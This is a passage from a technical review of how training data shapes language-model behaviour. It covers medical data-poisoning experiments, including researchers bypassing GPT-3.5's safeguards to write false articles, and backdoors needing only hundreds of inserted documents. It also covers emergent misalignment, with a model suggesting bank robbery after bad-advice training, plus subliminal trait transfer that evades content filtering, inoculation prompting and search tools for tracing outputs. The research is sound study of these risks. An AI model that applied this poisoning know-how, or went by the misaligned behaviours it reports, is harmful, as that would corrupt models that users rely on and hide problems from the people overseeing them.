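Suppose the developer trains a third group on other therapy transcripts, in which nobody labels defences, and these models average 26 per cent. Therapy text in general then accounts for 5 of the 8 points, and only 3 come from the specific content of the inserted transcripts. The 3 points are also much less certain. If runs in the third group have a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of this difference is about 2.4, so the true value could easily be zero. An experiment would need about 20 runs in each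 group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points. Scoring more answers per run would help somewhat, because sampling of answers could account for up to half of the variance among the control runs. A higher dose might help more, but the result would then apply to a different amount of text.

### False medical articles in The Pile

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) inserted false medical articles into The Pile, a popular open collection of training text, to simulate an attacker who plants misinformation on the web for developers to collect. The article's supplement divides The Pile by how easily an outsider could add to it. It classes PubMed, a database of medical research, as stable and Common Crawl, a copy of large parts of the open web, as vulnerable. Most mentions of medical concepts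 come from the PubMed parts, but a considerable number come from Common Crawl.

The researchers targeted terms from general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, left other terms alone as controls, and ran separate experiments on vaccines. They bypassed GPT-3.5-turbo's safeguards and used it to write 50,000 articles, 5,000 for each term, with an average length of 600 tokens.

The team trained its main models, which had 1.3 billion parameters, from scratch on 31.4 billion tokens. In the poisoned versions, false articles made up 0.5 or 1.0 per cent of the tokens and were scattered at random through training. The team also trained models with four billion parameters on 104.7 billion tokens, including one with false articles at 0.001 per cent of tokens.

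The researchers tested the models by giving them short openings to continue, such as a drug's name followed by "risks" or "treatment". They read hundreds of the resulting passages and judged whether the content was harmful. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measures what a model writes about a medical topic rather than how it advises a patient.

The poisoned models produced more misinformation on the targeted topics. TechSpot reports that they also produced more harmful content on medical subjects the articles did not cover. If so, the articles did more than teach individual false statements. The models may have learned to write about medicine in a misleading way, or the extra machine-written text may have made them less accurate generally. A control model trained on accurate articles written by GPT-3.5-turbo could distinguish between these explanations,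 but the supplement does not describe one.

The most widely quoted result is for the lowest dose. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reproduces a passage from the article stating that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content. The million tokens came from 2,000 articles. TechSpot reports that over 7 per cent of answers at this dose contained incorrect information. The 4.8 is presumably in percentage points, since a relative rise of 4.8 per cent on a rate that low would be about a third of a point, too small to detect in hundreds of passages.

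The supplement describes 0.001 per cent as the smallest dose at which the team found a significant increase. A study with more answers or more training runs might detect an effect at a lower dose, so misinformation below this level is not necessarily harmless.

The supplement lists one baseline and six poisoned models at 1.3 billion parameters, and describes no repeat runs with other seeds. With one model on each side of a comparison, a significance test can show that the two models answer differently, but not whether the articles or ordinary variation between runs caused the difference. If runs varied as much as in the worked example, the difference between two single models would have a standard error of about 4.5 points, nearly as large as the reported effect of 4.8 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because rates close to zero usually vary less. The results at larger doses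 are stronger evidence that false articles cause harmful answers than the 4.8-point effect is. All the experiments used The Pile, and a collection with a different amount of accurate text about vaccines might give a different figure.

The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard benchmarks, including two tests of general language ability and several sets of medical exam questions. These benchmarks can miss the effects of poisoning, because most exam questions have nothing to do with the targeted terms and a multiple-choice test doesn't show what a model writes when it continues a text freely. Some of the tests are also small. On the 272 clinical knowledge questions from MMLU, the difference between two models has a standard error of about 4 points. Models trained with and without inserted transcripts could likewise get identical benchmark scores but treat clients quite differently.

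Alber and colleagues tried three remedies on poisoned models. They added an instruction to follow evidence-based medicine, supplied related PubMed abstracts with the prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful content, although the first two may have failed partly because the models had not learned to follow instructions or use supplied text.

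They also proposed a filter for the model's output. GPT-4 breaks a passage into simple claims, each consisting of two medical concepts and a relation, such as a drug that may treat a disease. The filter looks for each claim in a database of 416,302 accepted medical relations and flags any it can't match. It caught 91.9 per cent of harmful passages, and 80.3 per cent of the passages it flagged were harmful. The F1 score, which combines the two figures, was 85.7 per cent.

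In practice, the share of false alarms could be much higher. Together with the reported overall accuracy of 78.1 per cent, these figures imply that about 71 per cent of the test passages were harmful and that the filter flagged more than half of the harmless ones. If only 7 per cent of a model's answers were harmful, and the filter performed equally well on them, roughly one flagged answer in nine would be harmful. The filter also cannot trace a claim to its source, because it would flag the same false statement whether it came from a planted article, an old textbook or the model's own error. It would also miss habits such as naming defences or using bodily metaphors, because they contain no false relation.

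### Editing documents and retraining from a checkpoint

Alber and colleagues added articles they had produced themselves. A developer can also test what documents already in the training data contribute, by changing them and repeating part of the training. Nadkarni and colleagues did this with OLMo 2, whose training data, document order and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved partway through training) are all public.

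They first chose test questions that the model began to answer correctly at a particular checkpoint. They then searched the preceding stretch of training data for documents from which it might have learned the answers, and replaced them with unrelated ones. They retrained the model on the altered data from the checkpoint at the start of that stretch, and tested it again. They did this for versions with one and seven billion parameters, repeating each run three or five times.

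For simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France, the researchers removed every document that mentioned both names. This changed 0.5 to 4.7 per cent of the documents in the stretch. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell, but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above what a model would score by always guessing the most common answer. Removing every document that mentioned either name stopped the learning completely, but required replacing between 17.3 and 43.7 per cent of the data. When the researchers instead moved relevant documents into an earlier stretch, the model learned more of the facts early, though not all of them. Scores on other facts hardly changed in any of these experiments, so the effects were fairly specific.

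More complex questions gave similar results. The researchers removed about 1,000 documents per question, which they found either by matching keywords or by comparing numerical representations of meaning. The table shows the smaller model's average accuracy on the chosen questions.

| Training data | School science questions (SciQ) | Questions from 57 subjects (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, training repeated | 89.8% | 89.8% |
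| Without documents found by keywords | 48.3% | 76.0% |
| Without documents found by meaning | 59.4% | 86.0% |
| Always guessing the most common answer | 25.0% | 26.9% |

The unchanged runs are an important control. Nadkarni and colleagues selected questions that the original model answered correctly, so its accuracy on them was 100 per cent by construction. Repeating the training with the same data lowered accuracy to about 90 per cent. Without that control, a developer would attribute about 10 extra points of the loss to the missing documents. A developer could make the same mistake in the transcript case by selecting client descriptions for which the model named a defence and then checking whether a retrained model still does so.

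Nadkarni and colleagues also studied gender bias, a behaviour closer to a clinical manner. Language models tend to be better at working out whom "he" or "she" refers to when the pronoun fits the stereotype of a profession. The researchers swapped the pronouns in training documents that mentioned professions for which the model showed this bias, and left the rest of the text unchanged. The bias decreased in both sizes of model. The experiment shows that researchers can test the cause of this diffuse behaviour without removing any documents.

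A developer could edit therapy transcripts in the same way, replacing each use of "defence" with a plain description of what the client does. This would test whether the labels affected only how the model words its assessments or also the assessments themselves.

These results come from very early in pretraining, when the models were learning quickly, and from stretches of only 150 or 500 training steps. A fully trained model has been trained on therapy language many times, so editing one batch of documents may change it less. A weak effect therefore doesn't show that the edited documents are irrelevant. Nadkarni and colleagues point out that a model may have learned the same thing from earlier data, or from a combination of documents that a search would miss.

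### The number or the share of inserted documents

To extrapolate from small models to large ones, Alber and colleagues assumed that false text has the same effect whenever it makes up the same share of the training data. They therefore projected that an attacker would need 20 times as many articles for a training set of two trillion tokens, 20 times the size of the one in their vaccine experiment.

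Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption for another kind of behaviour in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In the main experiment, the trigger made the model write gibberish. The team pretrained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, three times for each combination of settings. Whether the backdoor formed depended on the number of inserted documents far more than on their share of the training data. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest optimally trained ones, but a similar number of inserted documents, in the hundreds, was enough for all of them. The backdoor did not form when the team inserted too few.

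The same pattern appeared when the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and when the researchers fine-tuned finished models with between 1,000 and 100,000 ordinary examples. Further training on ordinary text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, so making an effect last may take a different amount of inserted material than creating it.

In *Hubble*, by contrast, Wei and colleagues found that models of the same size remembered inserted passages less well when the same passages were placed in 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. Differences in measurement may explain part of the discrepancy. Memorisation is measured by degree, so dilution shows up as a lower score, whereas a backdoor well above the threshold for success could weaken and still count as successful. Larger models also learn more from each example, which could offset the dilution. But model size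 can't be the whole explanation, because Souly and colleagues also halved and doubled the amount of ordinary text for models of a fixed size, with little effect on the backdoor.

A clinical manner may behave more like memorised text than like a backdoor, because the rest of the training data contains examples of other manners. In an invented example, a training set contains 20,000 documents about therapy, none of which labels defences, and the developer adds 2,000 that always do. About 9 per cent of the therapy documents now contain labels. If the original collection were ten times as large, the same 2,000 documents would make up only about 1 per cent. A trigger phrase that occurs nowhere else isn't diluted in this way, because every document that contains it pairs it with the same response, however large the collection. A model's habits don't simply match these proportions, but dilution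 might still weaken a clinical manner without weakening a backdoor.

A successful backdoor is also much easier to detect, because a model that suddenly writes gibberish has obviously changed, whereas the developer in the worked example needed repeated training runs to establish a shift of 8 points. Even without a trigger, two measurements of the same inserted material can differ widely, as in Tian and Rizoiu's city game. Souly and colleagues say they tested a narrow set of behaviours and leave open whether more complex ones need more data. The developer would have to train models on collections of both sizes to find out whether 2,000 transcripts would still change how a model counsels when the collection is ten times as large.

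## Insertions that change manner and character

In most of the insertion experiments so far, the model's behaviour changed on the same subject as the inserted text, as when false articles about vaccines led to false statements about vaccines. But fine-tuning on narrow material can also change how a model behaves on subjects the material doesn't cover. Training adjusts the weights to make the inserted answers more probable, and either a change limited to one subject or a change in the model's general manner can do this. A change in general manner affects answers on many subjects, and those answers may look nothing like the documents that caused it.

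### Training a model to make depressed choices

Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, trained models to choose as a depressed person might, then looked at how the models completed sentences about themselves. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 everyday scenarios based on the symptoms of major depression in DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses. Each scenario came with four possible reactions, two healthy and two maladaptive. In one, someone is invited to a party, and a maladaptive reaction is to stay at home so as not to bring everyone down. The model being trained had to answer with the number of a maladaptive reaction. Training counted only errors in that digit, so the model was not trained to write sad sentences.

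The researchers trained LoRA adapters for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. For comparison, they trained other copies to pick the healthy reactions in the same task.

The test used ten openings from the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, a psychological test in which people finish sentences such as "I feel". After that opening, the most probable next words in the healthy version were "grateful" (0.40), "excited" (0.09) and "good" (0.02). In the depressed version they were "tired" (0.08), "sad" (0.05) and "nothing" (0.04). Milano and Marocco measured the whole change with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

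$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)},$$

where P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of the next word w in the healthy and depressed versions. It is zero if the two versions agree completely. For Llama it averaged 0.88 on the ten personal openings and 0.50 on factual ones such as "The capital of France is". For Qwen the averages were 1.10 and 0.35. Negative words such as "tired" and "alone" accounted for most of the change.

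The reported effect sizes, again in standard deviations, are a Cohen's d of 1.28 for Llama and 1.43 for Qwen. Recalculating d from the published averages and confidence intervals gives almost the same values if the divergence on personal openings is compared with that on factual ones. So d seems to measure how much more the models changed on personal sentences than on factual ones, and gives little information about how gloomy they became. This comparison also tends to make d large, because a factual opening such as "The capital of France is" has one obvious continuation and so little room for change, while "I feel" has hundreds. Open but impersonal sentences, such as "The weather today was", would be a fairer comparison.

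Ten prompts are enough to show that the two versions complete these sentences differently, but give only a rough estimate of the effect's size. An approximate 95 per cent interval for Llama's d runs from 0.3 to 2.2. Milano and Marocco point out that each comparison uses a full probability distribution, but each distribution covers only one opening. They report no repeat training runs with other seeds.

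Their additional controls, trained on Qwen, help separate the effect of depressive content from other effects of the training. The questionnaire columns give the probability of choosing answers that indicate depression or paranoia. The last column uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure related to the one above.

| Reactions the model learned to choose | Depression questionnaire | Paranoia questionnaire | Change in sentence completions |
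|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Depressed | 0.88 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Paranoid | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.27 |
| Negative, without diagnostic criteria | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.20 |
| Random | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.15 |

Training the model to choose at random changed its sentence completions about two-thirds as much as training it to choose depressed reactions, so a large change in wording need not come from depressive content. Training on generally negative choices raised the depression score almost as much as training on depressed ones, but it also raised the paranoia score. Training on depressed choices left the paranoia score fairly low, and training on paranoid choices left the depression score low, which is better evidence for a specific effect. However, the model also answers the questionnaires by choosing a numbered option, so they resemble the training task much more than the sentence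 completions do.

Milano and Marocco's experiment shows that training on choices can change a model's language, but not that the model has an illness. Clinicians diagnose depression in a person from symptoms that last for weeks and cause distress or interfere with daily life, whereas Milano and Marocco measured word probabilities and choices between options. They also note that the questionnaires are not validated for artificial agents and that no clinician checked the training items.

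The answers in this training set are only the digits 1 to 4, so searching them for "tired" or "sad" would find nothing. The scenarios and reactions contain more clues, but a single item, such as one about a person who skips a party, is unremarkable. A reader would see the pattern only by noticing that the answers lean the same way in hundreds of items.

### Bad advice and harmful answers on other subjects

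Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow kind of harmful example. Betley and colleagues first reported it in 2025, after training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered requests for Python code with insecure code and didn't warn the user. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure code did not do this.

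Later experiments used bad advice instead of code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For every question it wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set with three seeds and tested the results on 44 prompts. Every set of wrong advice made the model broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

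Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This may be partly because the scoring treated absurd answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers. About 23 per cent of the prompts concerned health, and these were closer to the bad medical advice than to the other training sets.

Turner and colleagues (2025) made similar sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports recommendations. In one medical item, a user asks whether a new exercise routine and supplements affect eligibility to donate blood. The answer, which is wrong but hardly sinister, is that they make the user immediately ineligible for at least six months.

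*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports on models trained on material from the same three fields, each given 168 prompts outside its training subject, eight times per prompt. The share of misaligned answers was 26.8 per cent after medical training, 34.5 per cent after financial training and 27.3 per cent after sports training. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues reached 40 per cent with a 14-billion-parameter model. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found only 4.5 per cent when they trained the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1 on the bad medical advice and asked it Betley and colleagues' original eight questions. The models, prompts and scoring all differ, so these rates do not show which advice is most harmful. But in all these experiments most answers were not misaligned, so a developer who tries only a few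 prompts could miss the problem.

A model can become misaligned even when only part of its training data is bad. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and subtly incorrect health answers, 25 per cent incorrect answers was enough to cause mild misalignment. When they mixed secure and insecure code, it took 75 per cent insecure code.

Searching the training data for documents about banks or crime would not find the origin of the bank robbery answer, because the relevant examples are about cars. A reader who knew about cars could tell from the training set that the car advice was wrong, but not which of the 6,000 examples caused most of the harm. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) investigates that question with attribution methods, and a later section discusses it.

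### Does the model adopt a persona?

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment through the characters a model learns to imitate in pretraining. Novels, forums and film scripts contain many people who give reckless advice. When fine-tuning makes bad advice more probable, it may do so by strengthening the model's tendency to write as such a person, which would also make that person's other habits more probable.

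Their main evidence comes from comparing GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits this activity into many separate features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it (a later section explains how) made the original GPT-4o give harmful answers, and weakening it made the misaligned versions give fewer. This is good evidence that the feature influences the behaviour, but the word "persona" is the researchers' interpretation of the texts that activate it. Several of the other influential features involve sarcasm or understatement, which could equally be styles of writing.

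Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. The model became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a document for the model to imitate, so anyone investigating the origin of the misalignment would have to examine the grader.

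*Re-Emergent Misalignment: How Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in LLMs* (2025) offers a competing explanation, that fine-tuning damages the model's earlier safety training. If that were the whole explanation, fine-tuning should do little to a model that never had safety training. Wang and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it scored 7 per cent on their misalignment measure because of a few narrow problems. After training on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned, much like the ordinary version. This is strong evidence that lost safety training is not the whole explanation.

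Li, Dai and colleagues object to the idea of a persona itself. They argue that harmful behaviour spreads from the training data to similar prompts, and that researchers can predict this spread before any fine-tuning. They ran 822 prompts through the original model and measured how far its internal activity on each was from its average activity on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and training set, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. When they instead instructed four models to act evil, the correlation averaged only −0.08.

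The models varied widely around that average. With the evil instruction, the correlation was +0.69 for one model and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was almost the same, at −0.65. So for one of the four models, a prompted persona produced the pattern that is supposed to distinguish fine-tuning from a persona. The researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts before correlating them. This removes much of the noise, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. For the medical, financial and sports data, more open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data. Such prompts leave more room for a harmful answer, which could account for part of the correlation.

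Li, Dai and colleagues give good evidence against a complete switch to an evil character that behaves the same everywhere. But a persona could also depend on context, and Dubiński and colleagues propose that models learn "conditional personas", which appear when a prompt has something in common with the training data. This proposal seems compatible with both the internal features and the effect of distance.

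If the persona explanation is even partly right, a harmful answer comes from both the bad advice in the fine-tuning data, which made the character more likely to appear, and the pretraining text, which taught the model how such a character talks. An investigator who reads only the fine-tuning data would miss the second source. The same could apply to the transcripts in the running example. They might make the model speak more like a psychoanalyst in general, and it could then use metaphors that it had learned from novels and that no transcript contains.

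### The same answers under a different instruction

Betley and colleagues also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with users explicitly requesting it for educational purposes. This model did not become misaligned on their tests. The format of a request also matters. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote items such as the bad medical advice as programming tasks with the same content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average.

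Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, and removes it when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first tried it on maths answers written in Spanish and entirely in capitals. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 answered other questions in Spanish and in capitals. When the training examples included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals.

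The researchers then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of three kinds of training data that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without the instruction, each fine-tuned model gave far fewer misaligned answers than a model trained on the same data alone, though the one trained on insecure code still wrote it. One of the three datasets contained only unusual tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, so a reader looking for dangerous content would have approved every document in it. Training on that dataset without the instruction caused some misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

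Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the answers less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model in general. A simplified calculation shows how this could work. When a model learns to predict a token to which it gives probability p, the push on that token's score is proportional to 1 − p. If an instruction raises the probability of a harmful answer's first word from 0.05 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.10. Consistent with this, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions work better if they already elicit the behaviour strongly before training. Tan and colleagues also tried a placebo instruction that described a coding assistant in similar words but didn't mention the errors. It did not prevent misalignment, so the meaning of the added text matters.

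But the unwanted behaviour can remain. Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational code give misaligned answers when the test prompts contain cues from the training prompts. After inoculation, the instruction used in training or a harmless instruction of a similar form can bring the behaviour back. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring the behaviour back if it puts the model in an internal state close to the one it had during training. Similar wording was a weaker predictor. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen 2.5 models.

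Mixing harmful examples with ordinary ones can hide the problem in the same way. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were ordinary helpful conversations. When the researchers asked for answers formatted as a Python string, 22.3 per cent were misaligned. Without that request, the rate stayed below 0.4 per cent, even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the data.

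If two training sets contain the same assistant answers, a developer who compares only those answers may miss an instruction in one set that changes what the model learns. In the transcript case, a supervisor's introduction that presents a session as an example of excessive labelling might weaken the habit that the session would otherwise teach. The developer should therefore keep each transcript together with its introduction and prompt. The developer should also test the model with both neutral prompts and prompts that resemble the transcripts.

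### Traits that pass through numbers

In subliminal learning, a trait passes from one model to another through text that has no visible connection with that trait. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything except digits, spaces and simple punctuation, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12 per cent of the time before training and more than 60 per cent of the time afterwards. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no comparable effect.

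The researchers repeated the experiment with a GPT-4.1 teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. This time they also removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Almost 10 per cent of the student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1 per cent for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained on the teacher's written solutions to school maths problems instead, the rate was about 8 per cent, even though the researchers had deleted every wrong solution and any that another model flagged as suspicious. These rates are averages over five training runs, so one unusual seed is unlikely to explain them.

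Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depends on the teacher and student starting from the same model or closely matched ones. Traits did not pass reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and Qwen 2.5, but they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. This pattern suggests that the numbers did not contain a hidden message about owls, because other models should have been able to learn from one too. Showing a model the sequences in its prompt, without training it on them, had no effect.

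Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain this condition, and a simple case shows the idea. Suppose both models start with the same weights and the teacher acquires its trait through a small change in them, Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some unrelated input respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on that input then differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by Δ_S = ηJᵀJΔ_T, where η is a positive step size. It follows that

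$$\Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's weights therefore move partly in the same direction as the teacher's did, whatever the input was about, unless the teacher's change has no effect on the output for that input. The argument fails if the student and teacher start with different weights, because most of the difference in their outputs then has nothing to do with the trait. The theorem covers only one small step and does not predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of steps.

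In practice, the effect can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in openly available models, transfer strengthens and then weakens as the rank of the LoRA adapter increases, and disappears when all the weights are trained. Transfer also depended on the prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instruction placed before a conversation) as the training, but 12.9 per cent when the system prompt was empty. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent. The title may overstate the case, since Cloud and colleagues also found subliminal learning in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. Cloud and colleagues trained their GPT models through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and Nief and colleagues note that OpenAI does not disclose how the service works.

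Subliminal learning could also contribute to some cases of emergent misalignment, as Cloud and colleagues suggest. Wang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to write the bad advice and then trained GPT-4o on it, so some of the effect could have come from hidden regularities in the text. Subliminal learning can't be the whole explanation, because rewarding o3-mini for wrong answers had a similar effect without any text from a teacher.

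A developer who uses synthetic therapy transcripts may therefore miss an unwanted trait even after reading every one. If a copy of the same model had the trait when it wrote the transcripts, the trait might pass to the new model without appearing in any session. The developer would need a record of which model wrote each transcript and under what instructions. Transcripts that the same model wrote without the trait would be a useful control. The developer could also train a model from another family on the original transcripts. If that model acquires the trait too, the visible content is probably responsible. If it doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because model families also differ in how readily they learn a trait from ordinary text.

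## Searching the training data for matching text

The most direct way to trace something a model wrote is to search its training data for the same words. A model trained on therapy transcripts may well reuse phrases from them, and a text search requires neither the model's weights nor any further training. But some behaviour has no matching text to find. In subliminal learning, for example, a model picked up a preference for owls from number sequences that never mentioned them. Even when a search finds a match, it shows only that the words are in the training data, not that they contributed to the answer.

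### Exact matches

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. The user sees which passages of an answer occur word for word in this data, and in which documents.

The program looks for the longest run of tokens starting at each position in the answer that also occurs in the training data. A run can't continue past a full stop or a line break, and the program discards runs that lie inside longer ones. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the researchers' test, it keeps the 23 most distinctive runs and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then merges overlapping runs and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard keyword-search formula that gives more weight to rare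 words.

The program measures how distinctive a run is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, and it ranks runs with lower products higher. Ten common tokens that each make up 1 per cent of the data give a product of 10⁻²⁰, while two rare tokens that each occur once in a million give 10⁻¹². A long, ordinary phrase can therefore outrank a short technical term, so a developer who wants to trace a single label, such as "intellectualisation", should search for it directly.

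The search is fast because the program uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the training data, sorted by the text that begins there. To look up a phrase, the program checks the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. About 40 steps are enough for trillions of tokens. If the whole phrase doesn't occur, it would fall between two neighbouring entries in the list, and the longest match is the longest opening it shares with either of them. The program therefore needs only one lookup for each position in the answer, and tracing an answer took 4.46 seconds on average.

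GPT-4o judged the top-ranked document relevant in 63.3 per cent of 98 test conversations. "Relevant" means only that the document is on the right topic. Liu and colleagues warn users not to read the retrieved documents as causes of the answer, or even as evidence that it is true. But they justify the approach with the rule of thumb that documents with overlapping text are likely to be influential. This seems plausible for a long, unusual passage and much less so for a common phrase. Even for an unusual passage, the exact copies may not be essential, as the deletion experiment described earlier showed.

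Merging overlapping runs can also mislead users. If one transcript contains "you change the subject when" and another contains "the subject when he comes up", OLMoTrace could highlight "you change the subject when he comes up" as one passage, even if no document contains it. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) introduces a variant, SimpleTrace, that merges two runs only if the combined text occurs in the training data.

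Exact search may be better at tracing how a model explains a judgement than the judgement itself. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports an OLMoTrace analysis of moral judgements by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Few passages matched the training data. Of the matching tokens, 86 per cent were in the model's reasoning, 12 per cent in its explanation and about 1 per cent in its decision. The decisions were presumably much shorter than the reasoning, which would explain part of the difference. Short decisions are also hard to trace, because "yes" or "refer the client" matches a great many documents.

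### Matches with altered wording

Changing one word is enough to break an exact match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code in which variables and functions had been renamed. OLMoTrace did better than a competing method on snippets of seven tokens, which seldom contained a changed name. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 percentage points lower than that method on mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 per cent if the right source always comes first and 50 per cent if it always comes second. Each new name split the match into short fragments that many files shared. The same problem could arise with transcripts if the model repeats a therapist's remark but replaces "your father" with "your manager".

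Normalised matching ignores differences in capitalisation, punctuation and hyphenation. Fuzzy matching also tolerates a limited number of changed, missing or extra characters or words. Only fuzzy matching could match "your chest feels tight" with "your throat feels tight", and only if the limit were high enough to match many unrelated phrases too.

*SoftMatcha* (2025) addresses this by representing each word as a vector, a list of numbers that places words with similar uses close together. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, extended the method to a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, where 95 per cent of searches took less than 0.28 seconds. For two phrases of equal length, let c_i be the cosine similarity between the words in position i, which is 1 for identical words. The similarity of the phrases is

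$$1-\log_{\beta}\Big(1+\sum_i(\beta^{1-c_i}-1)\Big),\qquad \beta=10{,}000.$$

The similarity between two phrases is close to the lowest similarity between their matched words, but every poor match reduces it a little further. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, "medal" and "medals" 0.85, and the phrases "gold medal" and "bronze medals" 0.62. The method also allows extra or missing words, with only a small penalty for words like "the".

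If each word in a five-word phrase had 20 acceptable substitutes, there would be 3.2 million phrases to look up. The program avoids most of these lookups by building the phrases one word at a time and dropping any partial phrase that never occurs in the data.

Yoneda and colleagues used the method to find test questions in training data that exact search had missed. But it can match phrases that differ in meaning, such as "gold medal" and "bronze medal". Words with opposite meanings often have similar vectors because people use them in similar sentences, so in medical text a search for "increase the dose" might return "reduce the dose". Someone has to read the matches before treating them as support. The method also keeps the order of the words, so it would probably miss a passage where a therapist makes the same observation but structures the sentence differently.

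### Term frequency and clinical knowledge

Researchers can also count how often a term occurs and compare the count with how accurately models interpret it. Jia and colleagues estimated how many documents in open training collections use a clinical abbreviation in its medical sense. They then asked models what the abbreviation meant in each of 5,887 snippets from clinical notes, which covered 147 pairs of abbreviation and meaning.

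For each of three collections, the table shows the rank correlation between a model's accuracy on each pair and the estimated number of documents containing that pair. RedPajama is a later open reproduction of LLaMA's pretraining data, so neither LLaMA nor Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, was trained on RedPajama itself.

| Model | Collection used in pretraining | RedPajama | C4 | Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
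| OLMo Instruct | Dolma | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Flan T5 | C4 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| LLaMA 7B | LLaMA data (reproduced in RedPajama) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| Alpaca | LLaMA data (reproduced in RedPajama) | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

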